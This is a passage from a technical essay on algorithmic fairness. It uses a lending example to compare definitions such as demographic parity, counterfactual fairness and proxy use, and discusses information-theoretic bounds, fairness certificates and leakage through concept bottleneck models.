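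The lender may reply that the groups have different incomes and that it is entitled to consider income. A conditional version of the definition allows for this. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, define it as independence of the decision and the attribute among people with the same legitimate factors, L. If L is income, the income rule passes, since it treats all high earners alike and all low earners alike. The rule "approve if income is high and N = 0" fails, because it approves 80% of the high earners in group 0 and 20% of those in group 1.

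The two versions can give different results on real data. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) notes that demographic parity is subject to Simpson's paradox in the Berkeley data, so a pattern in the combined figures can disappear or reverse within each department.

A lender can also make the conditional test too easy to pass. If L contains everything the rule reads, people with the same L always get the same decision, so any rule that does not read A will pass. Our lender's neighbourhood rule would pass if the lender could persuade the auditor to count neighbourhood as a legitimate factor.

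### Gaps, bits and where to measure them

The acceptance gap and the mutual information between A and D do not determine each other unless both are zero. The income rule approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, a gap of 20 percentage points, and the mutual information is 0.029 bits. A lender that approved 20% of one group and nobody in the other would have the same gap, but the mutual information would be 0.108 bits, mainly because anyone approved would be certain to belong to the first group.

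The number of bits also depends on the sizes of the groups. If group 1 made up only 1% of applicants, approval rates of 60% and 40% would yield about 0.0012 bits, because there would be little uncertainty about anyone's group for the decision to remove. The members of group 1 would face the same disadvantage as before, but an auditor who looked only at the bits might miss it.

The result also depends on where the auditor measures. Suppose the lender's system has a bottleneck, and its encoder writes an explanation that includes both income and neighbourhood. The deciding component does not use the neighbourhood and approves all high earners. The decision still carries 0.029 bits of information about A, but the explanation carries 0.297 bits, about ten times as much. An audit of the decisions alone could not distinguish this system from one whose explanations never included the neighbourhood.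 The difference would matter if someone else read the explanations, or if the lender later retrained the deciding component and it began to use everything in them. If the deciding component sees only the explanation, the decision cannot carry information about A that the explanation lacks.

### Four rules that separate the definitions

The income rule doesn't take the attribute as a direct input, but the attribute still has a counterfactual effect on the decision, and the decision reveals information about the attribute. Three more rules satisfy other combinations of the definitions.

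The top-up rule approves everyone with a high income and, by lottery, one third of the low earners in group 1. In group 0 it approves the 300 high earners out of 500. In group 1 it approves 200 high earners and 100 of the 300 low earners. Both approval rates are 60%, so the decision carries no information about A. But the rule takes A as an input, and A has a counterfactual effect on the decision. The rule always refuses a low earner in group 0, who would have had at least a one-in-three chance of approval in group 1, whatever their income there. On average, group 1 loses 20 percentage points through income and gains 20 through the lottery, so the two effects cancel.

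For the northern rule, let A be a person's religion in a different population. Suppose that families in the north historically followed one religion and families in the south another. Everyone keeps their grandparents' religion, the two religions are equally common, and 70% of people live in the region their grandparents came from. The lender approves applicants who live in the north and rejects the rest, so it approves 70% of one religious group and 30% of the other. Each decision therefore carries about 0.12 bits of information about religion, because the grandparents' region is a common cause of religion and residence. But changing an applicant's religion would not change where they live, so A has no effect on the decision.

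The coin rule uses a fair coin toss recorded in each applicant's file. It approves people in group 0 whose coin shows heads and people in group 1 whose coin shows tails, which makes the decision an exclusive-or of group and coin. Half of each group gets a loan, so the decision alone reveals nothing about A. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group. The coin alone also reveals nothing about A, but anyone who sees both the coin and the decision can work out A with certainty.

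In the table, the disallowed paths are direct use of A and influence through neighbourhood, and income is an allowed path.

| Rule | No direct input | No counterfactual effect | No effect along disallowed paths | No statistical information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income: approve high earners | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail (0.029 bits) |
| Top-up: approve high earners and a third of low earners with A = 1 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
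| Northern: approve people in the north | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail (0.12 bits) |
| Coin: A exclusive-or a recorded coin | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Unlike these rules, the car insurer's rule takes A as an input even though A has no counterfactual effect on the premium. The insurer subtracts A from the driver's taste for red cars, so the premium depends only on aggressiveness and carries no information about the driver's group. A regulator who prohibited direct use of A would still object to the rule.

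### Assumptions that restore the implications

Some implications between the definitions depend on how A is related to the other inputs. If a rule does not read A, then A has no counterfactual effect on its decisions when A affects none of its inputs, and the rule satisfies parity when those inputs are jointly independent of A, as we saw with noninterference. *CAFP* (2026), which proposes averaging a model's predictions over counterfactual versions of a person, proves exact parity when this kind of independence holds and the groups are equal in size. The paper acknowledges that real datasets do not always meet these assumptions.

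The absence of a counterfactual effect implies demographic parity if A shares no common cause with the other variables. For example, if a coin flip assigned people to groups, the members of group 1 would, had they all belonged to group 0, have resembled its actual members and had the same approval rate as them. Under a counterfactually fair rule, this change of group would not have altered their approval rate, so the two groups' actual rates must be equal. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* proves the same result for a model of admissions with no common causes. Under this assumption, an acceptance gap refutes a claim of no counterfactual effect, but the absence of a gap does not confirm it, as the top-up rule shows.

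Even when an attribute is assigned at random in the population, the people in a dataset may not be a random sample. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) consider applicants to law school. Birth sex is close to random in the whole population, but some of the men who applied might never have taken the entrance test had they been born female, so the men's counterfactual selves need not resemble the women who did apply. The researchers prove that, if the attribute is as good as random in the general population, all truly counterfactually fair predictors satisfy parity in the selected sample if and only if selection preserves the resemblance between people's counterfactual selves and the actual members of the other group.

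They also show that Adult, one of the field's standard datasets, violates the condition. It contains every person in a census extract who meets certain criteria, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year, and men meet these criteria more often than women. A woman who meets them is certain to be in the data. For the condition to hold, her chance of inclusion if she had been a man would have to equal 100% multiplied by the ratio of men's inclusion rate to women's, which is impossible because the result is above 100%.

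### Whether counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two definitions are nearly the same. This would be convenient, since demographic parity is much easier to check. Kusner and colleagues had already described counterfactual fairness as "a counterfactual analog of demographic parity" in an appendix to their original paper, but Rosenblatt and Witter offer a theorem in each direction.

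To show that counterfactual fairness implies parity, they assume that the background factors behind a person's traits are independent of the attribute. The proof is then essentially the averaging argument above. For the other direction, they take any predictor that satisfies parity and declare its output to be an estimate, u, of a background factor. Parity guarantees that u is independent of A. They then define a second predictor that returns u. Changing A while keeping u fixed does not change the output, so the second predictor is counterfactually fair according to this causal model.

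The coin rule shows a drawback of this construction. Its decisions are independent of A, so we may treat the decision itself as a background trait and say that the lender approves people who have the trait. In that model, A has no effect. But keeping the trait fixed while changing an applicant's group would require turning over the coin. In the lender's actual program, the coin stays as it was and the decision flips. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor that satisfies parity can fail counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given in advance. Their theorem applies when the analyst has only the predictor and can choose the model.

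Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, objects to this step in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He argues that the proof treats a mathematical construct as a real cause of a person's traits. In his counterexample, a test score follows a bell curve in each group, and the predictor measures how many standard deviations a person is from their own group's average. The predictor therefore has the same distribution in both groups and satisfies parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between the scores each person would have had in the two groups. If the correlation is 1, everyone keeps their relative position and the predictor passes. If it is 0.5, someone one standard deviation above average in one group would be expected to be only half a standard deviation above average in the other,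 so the predictor fails. As with luck and income in the lending example, no data can reveal this correlation.

Parity leads to counterfactual fairness in some models. If X = A + U, as in the car insurance example, and U would be the same in either group, a linear predictor that combines X and A to achieve parity must be a function of X − A. Silva argues that this result depends on the assumption about U, and that even experiments could not confirm that assumption.

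Silva accepts the opposite implication in the basic case, where background factors are independent of the attribute, but not in general. The implication fails if the attribute and the background factors have common causes, as in the northern rule. Kusner and colleagues allow a predictor to use a cause of the attribute, but suggest that anyone who finds this counterintuitive should reconsider which attributes to protect. In the northern example, that would mean protecting both a person's religion and their grandparents' region.

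The experiments do not settle the matter. On law school data, Rosenblatt and Witter tested Kusner and colleagues' "knowledge" model. They found no sign that its predictions violated parity, and its typical error was 0.936. Two simple methods that rescale predictions within each group did as well on parity, with lower errors of 0.919 and 0.921. Another counterfactual method clearly failed the parity test. Silva replies that a method based on a wrong causal model does not achieve counterfactual fairness, so its failure is weak evidence about the definition. Rosenblatt and Witter also found that methods satisfying parity ranked the same students very differently, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that parity determines how a rule treats individuals.

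Some later work treats the equivalence as established. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), for example, cites it as a reason to reject counterfactual fairness. Silva's argument about definitions is stronger, because a lender's claim about an applicant concerns the process that actually produced the decision, and a causal model chosen to suit the rule cannot support it. But Rosenblatt and Witter have reason to be sceptical in practice. Fawkes and colleagues show that a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to a standard model satisfies parity on the data even if the model is wrong, in which case parity may be all the lender has achieved.

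### Causal contexts in which a group test is enough

Anthis and Veitch ask when an observable comparison between groups can replace the counterfactual test. They assume that nothing causes both A and the other variables, which rules out the northern example. They also assume faithfulness, meaning that causal effects do not cancel exactly, which rules out the top-up rule, where they do. Third, they assume that once we know A, only the inputs that A does not affect help to predict the outcome. Under these assumptions, the answer depends on how A came to be associated with the outcome in the data.

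If the association comes from measurement error, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. For example, race might affect whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime but not whether a person commits one. If instead A and the outcome both affect who enters the dataset, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalised odds, which requires equal rates of favourable predictions among people with the same outcome. If A and the inputs affect who enters the dataset, as when a bank has repayment records only for people who chose to be its customers, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to calibration, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same rate of good outcomes in both groups.

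They tested this on the Adult data with an artificial attribute and artificial biases, using a predictor designed to be counterfactually fair. Its acceptance gap was 0.05 percentage points under measurement error, about 13 points when selection depended on the outcome, and about 14 when selection depended on the inputs. A regulator who treated such a gap as evidence of a counterfactual effect would have been wrong in both selection settings.

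Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption about many natural processes, but less so about a rule that someone has adjusted to pass a test. A lender that tunes its model until the acceptance gap disappears may be balancing one effect of A against another. Anthis and Veitch suggest using existing group fairness tools to achieve counterfactual fairness, but this works only if the tools remove the effects of A instead of making them cancel.

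### Proxy use: association and influence together

The coin rule is a problem for anyone who looks only at decisions. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) propose looking inside the program instead, in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, and a companion paper on discrimination, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017). They say that a program has proxy use of A if some intermediate computation is both strongly associated with A and influential on the output. The definition thus combines an informational condition with a causal one. It has two thresholds:

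- Association, ε: the mutual information between the intermediate result and A, divided by the joint entropy of the two. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other.
- Influence, δ: the probability that the decision changes when we replace one random person's intermediate result with another's and leave the rest of the first person's data alone.

In the rule "approve if income is high and N = 0", the two conditions are equally influential, since swapping either one changes the decision with probability 0.25. But the neighbourhood condition has an association of 0.16 with A, compared with 0.015 for the income condition. If the thresholds for influence and association are both 0.1, only the neighbourhood condition meets the definition. The final decision's association with A is 0.09, which is below the threshold, so a check of the output alone would not have flagged the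 rule.

The input and A must each predict the other, because a detailed input often predicts A without being a stand-in for it. If only the last digit of a postcode predicts race, the definition should cover a program that uses that digit, but not every program that uses postcodes.

One of Datta and colleagues' examples is a bank that offers home loans to applicants from mostly white postcodes. To hide the pattern, it also makes offers to other applicants who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably decline. The association with race disappears completely if, for instance, half of each group is interested and the bank makes offers to interested people from white postcodes and uninterested people from Black ones. This is the coin rule with interest in place of the coin. Knowing the decision doesn't help predict an applicant's race, but the program checks whether the applicant's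 postcode is white, and the result of that check predicts race and changes the outcome.

Datta and colleagues first tried to define proxy use by what a program computes, whatever its code looks like. They wanted four properties:

- Explicit use: a program that reads A and is influenced by it has proxy use.
- Preprocessing: replacing an input with a perfect prediction of it from the other inputs does not remove proxy use.
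- Dummy: adding an input that the program ignores makes no difference.
- Independence: a program whose inputs are independent of A has no proxy use.

Datta and colleagues prove that no definition can satisfy all four properties. Let A and B be independent fair coins, and let C be A XOR B. A program that outputs C XOR A has proxy use, because A influences it. By the preprocessing property, the program still has proxy use when C is replaced with its perfect prediction, A XOR B. But the two appearances of A then cancel, so the program outputs B, which is independent of A, and the program therefore has no proxy use. They conclude that the definition must depend on how the program is written. Their final version satisfies modified forms of the four properties that refer to the program's text.

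The detection procedure calculates the association and influence of every expression in the program and reports the expressions that reach both thresholds. A person then decides whether each reported use is acceptable. If a use is unacceptable, a repair procedure replaces part of the program with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least.

Datta and colleagues trained a model to predict income from the Adult data, leaving out marital status. Using their procedure, they found that the model relied on a "relationship" field that was almost the same thing. When they removed that field and retrained the model, it used a combination of age, sex and capital losses as a new proxy for marital status. In a model of students' grades, they found that short study time was a proxy for alcohol use, but judged this acceptable because study time is relevant to grades. A credit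 model trained on Japanese data had an overall association with gender of only 0.005, but its first question, whether the applicant was jobless, had an association of 0.020. Datta and colleagues thought a lender might be able to justify that question on business grounds.

A proxy's association with an attribute and its influence on a decision do not explain why a program relies on it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes a variable's capacity to predict an attribute from a model's use of the variable, and notes that some definitions also require the capacity to be the reason for the use. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes one such account, a legal one from Prince and Schwarcz, in which a proxy must predict the outcome because the protected attribute is causally linked to the outcome. Suppose that people in neighbourhood 1 default more often only because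 their houses flood. Refusing them loans because of their neighbourhood would count as proxy use under Datta and colleagues' definition but would not meet Prince and Schwarcz's condition.

Because proxy use depends on the text of a program, a lender can also conceal it by rewriting the code. Suppose the bank with the hidden racial pattern serves 4,096 equally populated postcodes, half of them entirely white and half entirely Black. It could replace its test for white postcodes with a table that lists the decision for every combination of postcode and level of interest. The program would make the same decisions, but no step would compute whether a postcode is white. The postcode itself has an association with race of only 1/12, or about 0.08, because knowing a person's race does little to identify their postcode. The procedure would therefore report nothing at a threshold of 0.1. Datta and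 colleagues recognise that a determined adversary could defeat their method, and assume that whoever runs the system is cooperating with the audit.

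## What can be proved about a bottleneck

Suppose our lender rebuilds its system as a bottleneck, in which an encoder writes the explanation, E, and a second component decides from E alone. Some facts about this system follow from how the two parts are connected, regardless of what either has learned. Others depend on what the encoder writes, and still others on how applicants came to have the incomes and addresses on their forms.

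### What the wiring proves

Let a be the applicant's group and x the rest of the application. The encoder computes an explanation E = h(a, x), and the deciding component computes the decision D = g(E). Since E is g's only input, two applicants with the same explanation get the same decision, or the same chance of approval if g is randomized. In Pearl's terms, group membership A has no controlled direct effect on the decision with E held fixed. Any effect of A must pass through E, which statisticians call complete mediation.

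The proof assumes only that g has no other input. An engineer can check this without understanding what either component computes, but the check has to be thorough. An applicant number would let information bypass the bottleneck if g could use it to look up the file. A place in the queue would do the same if applications arrived sorted by neighbourhood. Any random choices must also be independent of the applicant.

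Some models called concept bottlenecks fail this check. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method that converts a trained model into a concept bottleneck. The converted models typically need an extra connection that bypasses the concepts to achieve competitive accuracy, and information can then reach the decision without appearing in any concept.

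A decision can depend on A even when the explanation E completely mediates A's influence. Suppose the encoder writes "group 0" or "group 1" and the deciding component approves group 0. A has no further influence once E is fixed, as the proof requires, but the decision depends only on A. Whatever the encoder writes, an auditor who compares only applicants with identical explanations will never find a difference between the groups. The first definition, no direct input, therefore has to apply to the whole system, which means g(h(0, x)) must equal g(h(1, x)) for every x.

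### From bits to approval rates

The wiring does set limits on the information that reaches the decision:

I(A; D) ≤ I(A; E) ≤ H(E) ≤ L,

where L is the length of the explanation in binary digits. The first step is the data processing inequality, which says that processing a message cannot add information about its source. To see why, consider what E and D together reveal about A. They reveal no more than E alone, because D is computed from E without looking at the application again. They also reveal at least as much as D alone. The second step holds because E cannot reveal more than the uncertainty about E itself. The third holds because L binary digits have only 2^L possible values.

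The limit on length gives little protection, since a binary attribute A needs only one bit, which a single yes/no entry can carry. An income score with 100 possible values can carry up to 6.6 bits, and a paragraph of text can carry hundreds. A short explanation protects only attributes with many possible values. For example, one yes/no entry cannot reveal which of 4,096 equally common postcodes an applicant lives in, because that takes 12 bits.

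A more useful limit concerns the acceptance gap. Let g(e) be the chance of approval for an applicant with explanation e. The gap is the size of

Σ g(e) × [P(e | A = 0) − P(e | A = 1)],

with the sum running over all possible explanations. Since g(e) lies between 0 and 1, the way to make the sum as large as possible is to approve everyone whose explanation is more common in group 0 and refuse everyone else. The resulting gap is the total variation distance between the two groups' explanations, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the square brackets. No deciding component can produce a larger gap, even if its designer wants to discriminate.

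If the encoder writes only "income: high" or "income: low", the total variation distance is 0.20, because 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have high incomes. The gap in approval rates therefore cannot exceed 20 percentage points. If the encoder also uses word order to mark each applicant's neighbourhood, as in the earlier example of "income: high" and "high income", the distance rises to 0.60. A deciding component can then produce a 60-point gap by approving everyone in neighbourhood 0. An auditor who calculated the limit from the stated income levels alone would get 20 points instead of 60.

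In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) prove that I(A; E) limits the gap in approval rates for any decision rule that uses only E. They point out that researchers had often justified limiting I(A; E) by the data processing inequality, which on its own implies nothing about approval rates.

We can calculate the sharpest version of this limit when the groups are equal in size. The least informative explanation that permits a gap of G is a single yes/no entry, with "yes" for a share (1 + G)/2 of one group and (1 − G)/2 of the other. Such an entry carries 1 − H₂((1 + G)/2) bits about A, where H₂(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For small gaps this is close to G²/1.39, so

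G ≤ √(1.39 × bits), approximately.

If the explanation E carries 0.01 bits about each applicant's group, the limit is √0.0139, or about 0.118, which still allows a gap of about 12 percentage points, such as approval rates of 56% and 44%. (The inequality that Gupta and colleagues published would allow about 24 points, because its proof uses a distance twice as large as necessary.) To guarantee a gap below 5 points, the lender would have to keep that information under 0.0018 bits, and for 1 point, under 0.00007 bits. The income rule's gap of 20 points is the largest that its 0.029 bits allow.

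A small number of bits is even less reassuring when the groups differ in size. If group 1 makes up 1% of applicants, a lender can approve 80% of group 0 and 25% of group 1 while E carries only 0.01 bits about group membership. An auditor should report the total variation distance, or calculate the bits as though the groups were equal in size.

### Why no architecture secures the counterfactual definition

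The counterfactual definition concerns what the system would have decided had the applicant belonged to the other group. The lender's engineers can find out how the system responds to a different application. But they would also need to know what the application would have contained, which depends on events before the lender received it.

The bottleneck that passes on income alone and approves high earners is not counterfactually fair in our example, because A affects income. The same system would be counterfactually fair in a population where A had no effect on income. This argument applies to any bottleneck that treats two possible applications differently, because we can imagine a population in which a change of group turns one into the other. Only a system that gives every applicant the same chance of approval is counterfactually fair in every population.

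When all the variables are discrete, the lender's encoder can rarely strip out the influence of A exactly. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that in almost every causal model of this kind, the only rules with no counterfactual effect are those that use only variables A does not affect. If A affects every variable, only constant rules remain. Exceptions require a coincidence, as in one of the paper's examples, where the attribute adds exactly 2 to a number and the outcome depends only on whether the number is odd or even. The paper leaves open how far the result extends to continuous variables, where corrections like the car insurer's can succeed.

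Removing all information about A from E is not enough either. Suppose E is a single yes/no entry, 60% of each group get a "yes", and the deciding component approves exactly those people. E then carries no information about A. Every applicant might get the same decision whichever group they were in, in which case A affects nobody. Alternatively, 20% of applicants might be approved in either group, 40% only in group 0, and 40% only in group 1. The approval rate is still 60% in both groups, but 80% of applicants would have received the opposite decision had they been in the other group.

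Fawkes and Evans use this classification to show that the same data can fit a whole range of causal models, only one of which has no counterfactual effect. They also prove that no set of independence conditions limits the share of people whose outcome would change. At an approval rate of 50%, everyone's outcome could change, as with the coin rule. Zero information in E guarantees that the fourth definition holds, whatever the deciding component does, but this guarantee is about groups and doesn't establish whether a particular applicant would have got the loan in the other group.

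### When a bottleneck secures the path-specific definition

A bottleneck can satisfy the path-specific definition under two conditions. Each entry in the explanation must contain no information beyond its stated meaning, and someone must have judged every concept in the explanation to be an acceptable basis for the decision.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, state the condition on meaning precisely. Let C be the true value of a concept, Z the entry that the encoder produces for it, and X the whole application. The condition is

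I(Z; X | C) = 0.

In words, once we know the true value of the concept, the entry contains no further information about the application. Ordinary training does not impose this condition. It rewards an encoder for entries that allow the concept to be recovered, and an entry that encoded the entire application would allow that too. For example, an encoder might give high earners an income score of 0.91 in neighbourhood 0 and 0.93 in neighbourhood 1. A human reader would take both scores to mean "high", but the deciding component could use the difference to infer the neighbourhood.

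The condition also has to hold for all entries jointly. An encoder could add random final digits to two scores so that the digits match for applicants from neighbourhood 0 and differ for everyone else. The two scores together would then reveal the neighbourhood, although neither would alone. If the encoder adds independent noise to each entry, as in Almudévar and colleagues' design, it is enough that each entry satisfies the condition separately.

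High accuracy is not evidence that the condition holds. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) shows how a model that is supposed to recognise whether a person is male can do better by hiding the name of a basketball team in its entry for "young". Our lender's encoder could likewise report every income correctly and still reveal the neighbourhood through word order.

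Sensible concept names also don't settle the question when there are many concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) reports that in models that score an image by its similarity to each concept's description, an image of a cat may activate "doors" or "body paint", and the model may use these activations. The paper cites earlier studies in which even random concepts kept accuracy high once the number of concepts approached the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation of an image.

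Training for accuracy can encourage leakage. Makonnen and colleagues explain that leakage occurs when the stated concepts leave out something in the input that helps to predict the outcome, which they say is common in practice. If neighbourhood predicts default and the list of concepts includes only income, an encoder that encodes the neighbourhood in the income entry will make the system more accurate. Deleting suspicious concepts may only move the information to other concepts. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, removed concepts associated with gender and found that the retrained model leaked gender through the remaining ones.

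Suppose, though, that the income entry carries only income. Every effect of A on the decision then runs through income. Whether this satisfies the path-specific definition depends on a judgment about income that an engineer can't make by inspecting the system alone. In the variant where living in neighbourhood 1 lowers a person's income, A affects neighbourhood, neighbourhood affects income and income affects the decision. A lender that treats income as a resolving variable, in Kilbertus and colleagues' sense, could accept uncorrected income as a concept, but a lender that disallows every path through neighbourhood could not.

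### Estimates and certificates

A lender using the limits on bits or on the gap has to know how much E reveals about A. The usual way to estimate this is to train another model, an adversary, to guess A from E. Researchers score the adversary by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy in the two groups. If its balanced accuracy is b, then, apart from sampling error, E permits a gap of at least 2b − 1. If no adversary could do better, 2b − 1 equals the total variation distance and is therefore the largest possible gap.

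Nobody knows whether a better adversary exists. In the word-order example, an adversary that ignored word order and predicted A from income would be right 60% of the time, which suggests a maximum gap of 20 points. One that also used word order would be right 80% of the time, which gives the true maximum of 60 points. An adversary's failure to recover A therefore gives only a lower bound on leakage, while a guarantee needs an upper bound.

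Other tests have the same limitation. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports no sign of leakage in its own model, but this means only that two tests did not detect any. Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage in bits by comparing two trained classifiers. The estimates varied with the type of classifier and were occasionally negative, although true leakage cannot be.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, obtain an upper bound by restricting the encoder. Theirs is a decision tree that sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. The best adversary is then easy to describe, because for each cell it guesses the group whose members are more likely to fall there. The certificate takes three steps:

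1. Fix the encoder, then count the members of each group in each cell, using data that played no part in training it.
2. Replace each observed proportion with a pessimistic value that allows for sampling error.
3. Combine the cells, with a further allowance for error in their sizes, to get a limit on the best adversary's balanced accuracy and hence on the gap.

With 95% confidence, the result exceeds the gap of any classifier that uses only the cells. Jovanović and colleagues assume nothing about the classifier or the distribution of the data, but they do assume that the records are independent draws from the population the certificate covers. A certificate based on last year's applicants may therefore not hold if this year's applicants come from a different population.

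The limit gets tighter as the sample grows. For our lender's two-valued income explanation, the true maximum is 20 points. With 1,000 applicants, 500 in each group, a standard calculation would give a 95% confidence interval with an upper end of about 26 points. With 100,000 applicants, the upper end would be 20.6.

On real datasets, Jovanović and colleagues needed more cells and got looser limits. In one experiment on health records, with age as the attribute, a classifier had an accuracy of 79.3% and a gap of 26.2 points, and the certified maximum gap was 39.1 points. They then trained 24 more classifiers on the same representations, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below 39.1 points. When they reused such representations for five other medical predictions and kept the measured gap within 5 points, the certified maximum ranged from 12 to 57 points. A regulator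 could not have used any of these certificates to rule out a gap above 5 points.

The cells can also serve as readable explanations. One encoder for census data had only six cells, one of which contained people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. This method cannot certify free-text explanations. If every applicant receives a different paragraph, each cell contains one person, and the counts provide almost no evidence of how often each group would receive that paragraph. A lender that wanted this kind of guarantee would have to choose its explanations from a fixed list.

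Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) sought tighter limits in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. Their method lets the user choose the largest acceptable gap and the probability of exceeding it. It trains an encoder, trains an adversary against it and tests the adversary on held-out data. The method releases the encoder only if the test supports the chosen limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. On three datasets, with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the encoders met the limit in at least 90% of runs. FARE also kept gaps low, but its certified limits were often several times larger than the target.

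The tighter figures rest on a stronger assumption. Luo and colleagues' proof requires the best possible adversary, but in practice they substitute one they trained. If that adversary misses a channel such as word order, the guarantee fails without any sign in the output. They also assume that records are independent and that there is enough data for a t-test to be valid. FARE's limits are looser, but they don't depend on how well an adversary is trained.

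*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a procedure that removes every trace of an attribute from a representation if the representation has finitely many possible values and their distribution is known. A lender usually has to estimate that distribution. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the dependence between a learned representation and the attribute approaches that of an ideal solution to the training problem as the amount of data grows. The ideal solution trades fairness against accuracy, so it may still depend on the attribute.

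### Seven designs

If the encoder takes A as input, it can copy A into E, so none of the four definitions is guaranteed to hold. The lender could still prove separately that changing A alone never changes the decision. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to modify a trained network that treats similar individuals differently. On the cases used for the repair, the method provably removed all of this unfairness, whereas earlier methods reduced the certified rate by only 60–70%. On other data, unfairness remained at average rates of 0.43% and 0.33%. The no-direct-input definition covers every possible application, so a proof for the repair cases alone does not prove that the definition holds.

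Deleting A from the encoder's input proves that the decision does not use A directly, provided that the system cannot get A from elsewhere. Whether the decision meets the other definitions depends on the remaining inputs, as we saw with noninterference. *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* (2024) concludes that removing the attribute eliminates the disparity between groups, but it assumes that there are no proxies. Omitting A during training can also increase the weight that a model gives to proxies for A.

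Restricting concepts to yes or no stops the encoder from revealing the neighbourhood through scores of 0.91 and 0.93, but the encoder can still label borderline cases differently in the two neighbourhoods. If "stable employment" is debatable for a fifth of applicants, it might label those from neighbourhood 0 "yes" and those from neighbourhood 1 "no". Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that yes/no concepts leak too, although less than scores do. Yes/no concepts also have the advantage that their cells can be counted. Ten concepts allow 1,024 different explanations, which a large lender could certify, but 20 allow more than a million.

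Independent training removes an incentive to leak. In joint training, the encoder and the deciding component learn together, so the encoder is rewarded for anything that improves the final decision. In independent training, the encoder learns only to match human labels for the concepts, and the deciding component learns from those labels and never sees the encoder's output. Galliamov and colleagues cite evidence that independent training comes closest to what concept bottlenecks are meant to achieve. It still proves nothing about the finished system, because the encoder may use neighbourhood to guess a concept that is hard to judge, and the human labels may themselves reflect the applicant's group.

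Training can also penalise information in E directly, as Galliamov and colleagues and Almudévar and colleagues do, but the finished model may not reach the objective that the penalty sets. Adding noise to E deliberately does give a proof. Suppose E is one yes/no entry and the system flips it at random 40% of the time. Whatever the encoder wrote, E then carries at most 0.029 bits about A, and the gap cannot exceed 20 points. However, the noise also makes a correct entry for income wrong 40% of the time. It must also be strong enough to limit what the whole explanation reveals, not just each entry. If E has ten such entries and the encoder writes A into all of them, a deciding component that takes a majority vote can still produce a gap of 47 points.

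Finally, people could supply the concept values. This removes the encoder's leakage but may introduce their own. A loan officer who meets an applicant and records "good character: no" has seen the applicant's sex and perhaps their race, and the entry may reflect both. An officer who copies income from a tax return has much less discretion, so the entry carries almost nothing beyond its meaning. If people correct only some of a model's entries, the rest can still leak. Almudévar and colleagues explain that correcting a yes/no concept in a standard model usually means replacing the encoder's score with a fixed low or high value. This erases whatever else that score carried.

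In the table, the "meaning condition" requires that the entries together carry nothing beyond their stated meaning and that someone has approved every concept, regardless of what caused its value. "No" means that the definition can fail even if A neither affects nor predicts anything else on the form. The designs from the third row onwards assume that the lender has also deleted A from the input.

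| Design | No direct input | No counterfactual effect | No effect along disallowed paths | No statistical information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder sees A | Only with a separate proof for every application | No | Under the meaning condition | No |
| A deleted from the input | Proved | If A affects none of the remaining inputs | If no disallowed path runs through the remaining inputs, or under the meaning condition | If the remaining inputs are jointly independent of A |
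| Yes/no concepts | Proved | As for deletion | As for deletion | As for deletion; a certificate can limit the gap at a stated confidence |
| Separate training | Proved | As for deletion | As for deletion | As for deletion |
| E trained to carry little about A | Proved | As for deletion | As for deletion | If E is exactly independent of A, which training does not ensure |
| E with random noise | Proved | As for deletion | As for deletion | Gap limited by proof; zero for every encoder only if the noise destroys E |
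| People supply the values | Proved if they cannot see A | If A affects nothing they see | Under the meaning condition | If everything they see is jointly independent of A |

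## Experiments on leakage through concept bottlenecks

A bottleneck guarantees that a decision meets the path-specific definition only if an entry such as "income: high" carries no information beyond income. Researchers have tested whether trained concept bottlenecks meet this condition since 2021, mostly with pictures of birds, digits and everyday objects. In models that pass numerical scores to the deciding component, the scores have usually carried other information too.

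### Telling odd from even with two useless concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gave the design its name. In one example, a model predicts the severity of a patient's arthritis from concepts such as "bone spurs". The paper compared joint and independent training with a third method, sequential training, in which the encoder learns first and the deciding component then learns from the encoder's output. All three produced models about as accurate as ordinary neural networks. This may be because the concepts captured everything relevant, or because the entries carried more information than their names suggested.

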